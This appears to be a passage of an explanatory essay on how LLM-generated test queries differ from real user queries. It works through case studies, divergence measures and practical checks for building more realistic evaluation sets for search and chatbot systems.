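| System | Generated queries (mean length) | Human queries (mean length) | Source of the human queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| University chatbot | 1,851 (15.7 words) | 322 (6.8 words) | survey of 89 students before launch |
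| Danish encyclopedia | three sets of 1,000 (21.5, 14.4 and 6.5 words) | 1,000 (7.0 words) | the site's search logs |
| Car marketplace | 118,098 (17.6 words) | 15,304 (4.8 words) | one month of live searches |
| | | 1,214 (14.3 words) | nine annotators |

### What students asked

The chatbot in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* answers questions about timetables, scholarships and paperwork at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. It had not launched and had no logs, so its developers asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies. Google's Gemini Notebook generated other questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. A typical generated question asks what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?"

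The generated queries differed from the students' queries as much in topic as in wording. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' queries but only 8.3% of the generated ones. Questions on internships were about four times as common among the generated queries as among the students', and questions on theses five times as common.

For 157 of the students' 322 queries (49%), no single page in the chatbot's collection held the answer. These queries needed live data or personal details, or were too vague to match to one page. Every generated question had a matching page, so a test of only generated questions would never check whether the chatbot can say when it has no answer or ask the student to clarify.

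The developers used the other 165 queries to test three ways of searching the collection. They scored each by how often the right page was among the first five results.

| Search method | Generated questions | Students' queries | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, first database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 seconds |
| By meaning, second database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 seconds |
| By meaning and keywords, second database | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 seconds |

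Success rates were 29 to 37 percentage points lower on the students' queries than on the generated ones. A team that relied on the generated queries would choose the third method, which takes eight times as long as the first and found the right page no more often for students. Keyword matching helps with long questions full of specific terms, which the students seldom wrote. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* describes the result as a reversal of the ranking, but the difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is only three queries out of 165 (90 and 87), too few to show that adding keywords made the search worse.

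The students' queries are a flawed test too, because a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would also score 54.5% on them, compared with 23.3% on the generated questions. That program has an unfair advantage, since someone has to see the queries before choosing the pages. Even so, matching its score is only weak evidence that a real search method works well.

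### More questions, same topics

A set of 165 queries can look different from a set of 1,851 by chance alone. To rule this out, the study measured the distance between the two mixes of topics with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P(c) be the share of real queries on topic c, Q(c) the share of generated ones, and M(c) the average of the two. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from M is

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(c) × log₂[P(c)/M(c)],

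and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The divergence between the two topic mixes is 0 bits when they are identical and 1 bit when they have no topic in common. Suppose 80% of calendar users want to move a meeting and 20% want to convert a time. If the generator reverses those shares, the divergence is 0.28 bits.

The university's generated and student questions were 0.203 bits apart. The study then drew random samples of 165 generated questions, 1,000 times, and these were on average only 0.016 bits from the full generated set. With the third search method, success on these samples never fell below 82.4%, compared with 52.7% on the students' questions. The difference in set size therefore explains neither the distance between the two sets nor the difference in success.

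A draw of 165 questions covered, on average, 93% of the 17 topics in the full set. The other 1,686 questions mostly added more documents. The full set had no questions about the academic calendar, and running the same generator for longer would probably not have produced any.

### Matching the length didn't match the results

*The Coverage Illusion* allows a sharper test because it includes a generated set about as short as real queries. It took 1,000 queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,000 questions from the articles, and an older model rewrote each one twice, as a keyword phrase and as a conversational question.

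The encyclopedia's assistant declines to answer if its search finds nothing. A search by meaning and keywords found something for 72.2% of real queries. A method called HyDE, which takes more computation, has a language model write an imaginary answer and then searches for real text that resembles it. This raised the figure to 86.4%.

The study's headline comparison, that over 90% of synthetic queries need this kind of rewriting by a model but only 27.8% of real ones do, uses two different measures. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the low-compute search found nothing. The figure of over 90% is based on how often the higher-compute methods found something for synthetic queries, which was 93% to 95% of the time. Applying the rule used for real queries to the study's published counts implies that between 21% and 38% of synthetic queries would need rewriting, depending on the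 set.

The synthetic queries could still mislead a builder. The next table compares using HyDE on every query with first trying a search that takes less compute and rewriting the query only if that search finds nothing. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a query with no results got 1.

| Query set | Mean length | Cheap search first | HyDE every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 7.0 words | 4.08 | 3.94 |
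| Generated, as keywords | 6.5 words | 4.47 | 4.61 |
| Generated, as conversation | 14.4 words | 4.62 | 4.61 |
| Generated, original wording | 21.5 words | 4.56 | 4.61 |

On real queries, trying the faster search first gave better answers and took about a third less time. The keyword set is closest to real queries in length, but its results support the wrong choice most strongly. HyDE's lead over the faster search in finding articles was 32.9 points on that set, compared with 14.2 on real queries and roughly 14 to 16 on the conversational questions, which are twice as long as real queries.

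Rewriting a question as keywords keeps most of its content. One generated keyword query translates as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style", which still includes the details of a question written by a model that had just read the article. A real user typed the Danish for "Human anatomy". Real users often name a topic, and keyword search can match that name directly to an article.

### Which human queries to compare with

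The queries in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* come from Autotrader UK, a car marketplace. Six language models used nine kinds of prompt to turn sets of search filters, such as a make, a maximum price and a mileage limit, into queries. Some prompts asked for a particular personality or suggested adjectives, and some set the syntax, such as a bare noun phrase or a telegraphic fragment.

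To measure how close each batch came to human queries, the study used an embedding model to turn every query into a vector. The vectors all have the same length, so each batch forms a cloud of points on the surface of a sphere. A kind of bell curve fitted on the sphere summarizes each cloud by its centre and spread. The distance between two batches depends on how poorly each batch's curve describes the other batch, so batches are close if their clouds have similar centres and spreads. The measure doesn't capture finer differences, such as several separate clumps within a cloud.

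Of the nine batches, the four closest to live searches came from the kinds of prompt that set the syntax. Adding a syntax instruction reduced the distance in every matched comparison, by 61 to 116 units from starting points of about 900 to 945. Even these batches were not close to live searches: with syntax instructions alone, the queries still averaged 15.7 words, more than three times the length of live ones.

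The study then trained a small parser on each batch to turn queries back into filters, and tested the parsers on the annotators' queries, most of which came from the scenario cards about imaginary shoppers. Parsers trained on batches closer to the card queries tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.917, where −1 would mean that a closer batch always produced a more accurate parser. For distance to live searches, the correlation was only −0.350, which could easily be chance with nine batches.

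Nobody tested the parsers on live queries, so this doesn't show that resembling live traffic is useless. Distance from the card queries predicted accuracy mainly on card queries, as one might expect. If a builder tunes a generator until its output resembles commissioned queries, the benchmark will measure performance on commissioned queries.

For 156 of the queries, the annotators saw no scenario and typed a search of their own. Ranking the nine batches by these queries gave the same order as ranking them by 15,304 live searches, except that one pair of neighbours was swapped. The card queries matched live traffic much less closely. A company without logs may therefore learn a lot by asking people what they would type, without showing them anything first. Those queries will probably still be too wordy, since the 156 averaged 9.5 words.

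Survey answers at Airbnb were also longer than real queries. Before launch, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CASTLE*, asked people what they would type to find accommodation for a given trip. The 500 answers averaged 7.2 words, compared with 4.4 for 7,165 live queries. Answers in the student survey may also be too long, or they may be too short, since *Beyond Benchmark Scores* suggests that tired respondents write less than they would to a chatbot.

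Making queries terse can also damage them. Queries written under syntax instructions tended to lose words such as "under" and "within", which show whether a price is a maximum or a minimum. Three LLM judges reviewed the 927 synthetic queries that every parser got wrong and found, by majority vote, that 37% did not match their filters. The figure was 43% for bare noun phrases and 26% for noun phrases that kept their prepositions. In the calendar category, shortening a request for a call before Friday to "call denver osaka friday" would produce a very natural query with the wrong answer attached.

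### Missing and invented behaviour

KL divergence depends on the order in which two distributions are compared, so computing it both ways helps diagnose a generator's faults. If P is the share of each kind of query among real queries and Q is its share among generated ones, the forward version, KL(P‖Q), is large when users often send a kind of query that the generator rarely produces, and the backward version, KL(Q‖P), is large when the generator often produces a kind that users rarely send. The forward version is infinite if the generator never produces a kind of query that users send, so researchers usually add a small constant to every count.

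*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) applied all three divergences to 24 language models that simulated users. Each model received the goal of a real WildChat conversation and talked to an assistant. Another model described the user's behavior in each conversation, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

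Comparing real users with other real users who had similar goals gives a baseline Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulated users scored 0.246 and 0.411, and the model behind the second figure had been trained on WildChat itself. In coding, one of the best simulators did not reproduce the terse, businesslike messages that real users send and instead produced enthusiastic ones with greetings and thanks.

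When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of the conversations instead, the distances looked small, because two conversations about the same goal share much of their vocabulary however differently the users behave. A builder who compares calendar queries by embedding alone could also underestimate how much they differ, since the queries will all mention cities and times.

Generated queries also tend to reflect knowledge a real searcher wouldn't have. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same short background stories that crowdworkers had used to write search queries. In one story, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. People searched for its symptoms in humans, while a model added "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the searcher would probably learn only from the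 results.

About a third of queries from an ordinary prompt contained a term that appeared in relevant documents but in neither the story nor any human query. Telling the model to avoid such terms lowered this to one in five. These figures are probably too high, because human checkers thought only 68% of a sample of the flagged terms needed personal experience or research. The terms also explained less than 2% of the variation in search scores. The wider difference in vocabulary mattered more, and it remained when Ma and colleagues compared human and generated queries of equal length.

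Human-written benchmarks can also include more detail than real users give. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 requests that users made to coding assistants with 1,229 problems from two versions of the SWE-bench coding test. In 88% of the real requests, users gave little beyond the problem and perhaps the action they wanted, as in "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the benchmark problems had so little detail.

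Some comparisons are more favourable to generators. In a blind test from *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), people mostly rated 150 generated queries for finding scientific papers as tied with human-written ones. Queries produced by simply asking a model did much worse, so the generation method mattered. But because this kind of test compares queries in pairs, it can miss a skewed mix across the whole set.

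*DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) goes further by comparing search results. Its queries describe something a person half remembers, such as a film whose title they have forgotten. Generated queries did about as well as the originals with every search method, except that one method found more of the right articles with the originals when it returned long lists of results. People who can't remember a name have to describe the thing at length, so the usual wordiness of generated queries may be less of a problem for this kind of search.

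### Three checks on a generated set

A builder can compare the lengths of generated and real queries before running any model, but should look at more than the average. At Airbnb, two earlier generation methods produced queries averaging 6.0 words, closer to the live average of 4.4 than the survey answers were. But almost all of the generated queries had three to eight words, while 35% of live queries had one or two. The survey answers matched the full distribution of lengths much better, with a forward KL divergence from live queries of 0.15, compared with 9.5 and 9.3 for the two methods. The calendar company should therefore compare the shares of very short and very long queries. It has plenty of ordinary scheduling queries, which it can use as a stand-in for real queries in the rare category.

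The second check compares the mix of intents in the two sets. Each query is labeled by what the user wants, such as moving a meeting or converting a time. The labels come from the real queries, because labels drawn from the generated set would miss any intent the generator never produced. The divergence between the two mixes is hard to interpret without a baseline. The builder can get one by splitting the real queries in half at random and comparing the halves.

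Finally, the builder should count the queries that the assistant can't answer without more information. An example from the calendar category is "can everyone do thursday" from a user who hasn't said who everyone is. Suppose half of real queries are incomplete in this way, and an assistant handles 90% of complete queries well but only 40% of incomplete ones. Its true success rate is 65%, but its measured rate on a generated set with no incomplete queries would be 90%.

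These checks take little work. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* recommends collecting 50 to 100 queries from intended users before launch, and comparing their lengths and intents with those of the generated queries doesn't require an answer key. Wei and colleagues run automatic versions every day at Airbnb and hold back any batch of generated queries whose lengths differ too much from those of the human-written examples that guide the generator.

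Passing all three checks doesn't guarantee correct scores. The encyclopedia's keyword queries had nearly the right average length and still favoured the wrong search method. A failed check is more informative, because the builder then knows what to fix.

### Using real and generated sets side by side

One defense of generated sets is that they are supposed to differ from real traffic. Builders fill rare categories because users seldom ask about them, so a set with the natural mix would again have too few queries in those categories. Wei and colleagues make this case for unusual property types and odd combinations of amenities, which are rare in Airbnb's logs but important for a robust search engine. The university's generated questions came from 165 pages, while the students' queries led to only 53. If the developers had used only the students' queries, at least 112 of the 165 pages would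 have gone untested.

The reply is right about the mix between categories, because natural weights can restore the balance in an overall score. It doesn't apply to differences within a category, which distort that category's own score. At the university, students' queries scored lower than generated ones in six of the seven largest topics that both sets covered. The exception was class schedules, where students' broad keywords easily matched the main schedule page and the generated questions were too complicated.

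Comparing scores on the two sets can help locate a fault. The university's third search method found the right page for 90% of well-formed questions, so most pages were in the index and could be found. Its failures on students' queries therefore had more to do with short or vague wording, or with the particular pages students wanted, than with a broken index. If both scores had been low, the developers would have had reason to check the index first.

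*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes test sets built on this principle. They combine real prompts with their messy wording intact, expert prompts for situations that users seldom raise, and synthetic prompts to fill the remaining gaps. For the calendar company, the simplest version is to report separate scores for the 10 real queries and the 90 generated ones. Ten queries can expose only a large bias. If an assistant gets 80% of the generated queries right and its true accuracy on real ones is the same, it will get 4 or fewer of the 10 right less than 1% of the time. It will get 6 or fewer right about 12% of the time, so that result would prove little.

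### When there is almost nothing to compare with

The checks work worst in rare categories, where a builder has few real queries to compare against and most needs generated ones. For example, a kind of request that makes up a tenth of all calendar queries will be missing from a random sample of 10 real ones about 35% of the time. If the generator leaves it out too, the checks won't catch the omission.

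Measuring a distance doesn't help either with so few queries. If a category had 17 equally common topics, 10 real queries drawn from it would differ from the true mix by an average of 0.36 bits by chance alone, well above the 0.203 bits between what the university's students asked and what the generator wrote. Similarly, if 5 of the 10 calendar queries were incomplete, the true share of incomplete queries could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

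Borrowing from better-known categories helps with wording but is risky for other features. Among the students' queries, a single page could answer 30% of those about syllabuses and electives, 47% of those about class schedules and all of those about the academic calendar. A developer could not have predicted any one of these figures from the other two. The direction of the difference between real and generated scores can also change between categories, as the class schedule exception shows.

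AI Evals FAQ's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) lists cases where accurate evaluation needs real data, including those where nobody can verify whether synthetic data is realistic. A category with no real queries fits that description, and one with 10 comes close. Knowledgeable people can still check whether the generated items are answerable and correctly labelled, but they would have to guess how users phrase such requests and which ones they send most often.

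After launch, Wei and colleagues add up to 200 live queries a week to the examples that guide their generator, chosen to cover every range of lengths. Using live queries instead of survey answers as the examples reduced the divergence in query length from 1.01 to 0.75. But only 8% of the generated queries had one or two words, compared with 35% of live ones. For example, when a user typed "cabin", the generator's version was "cozy mountain cabin near ski resort".
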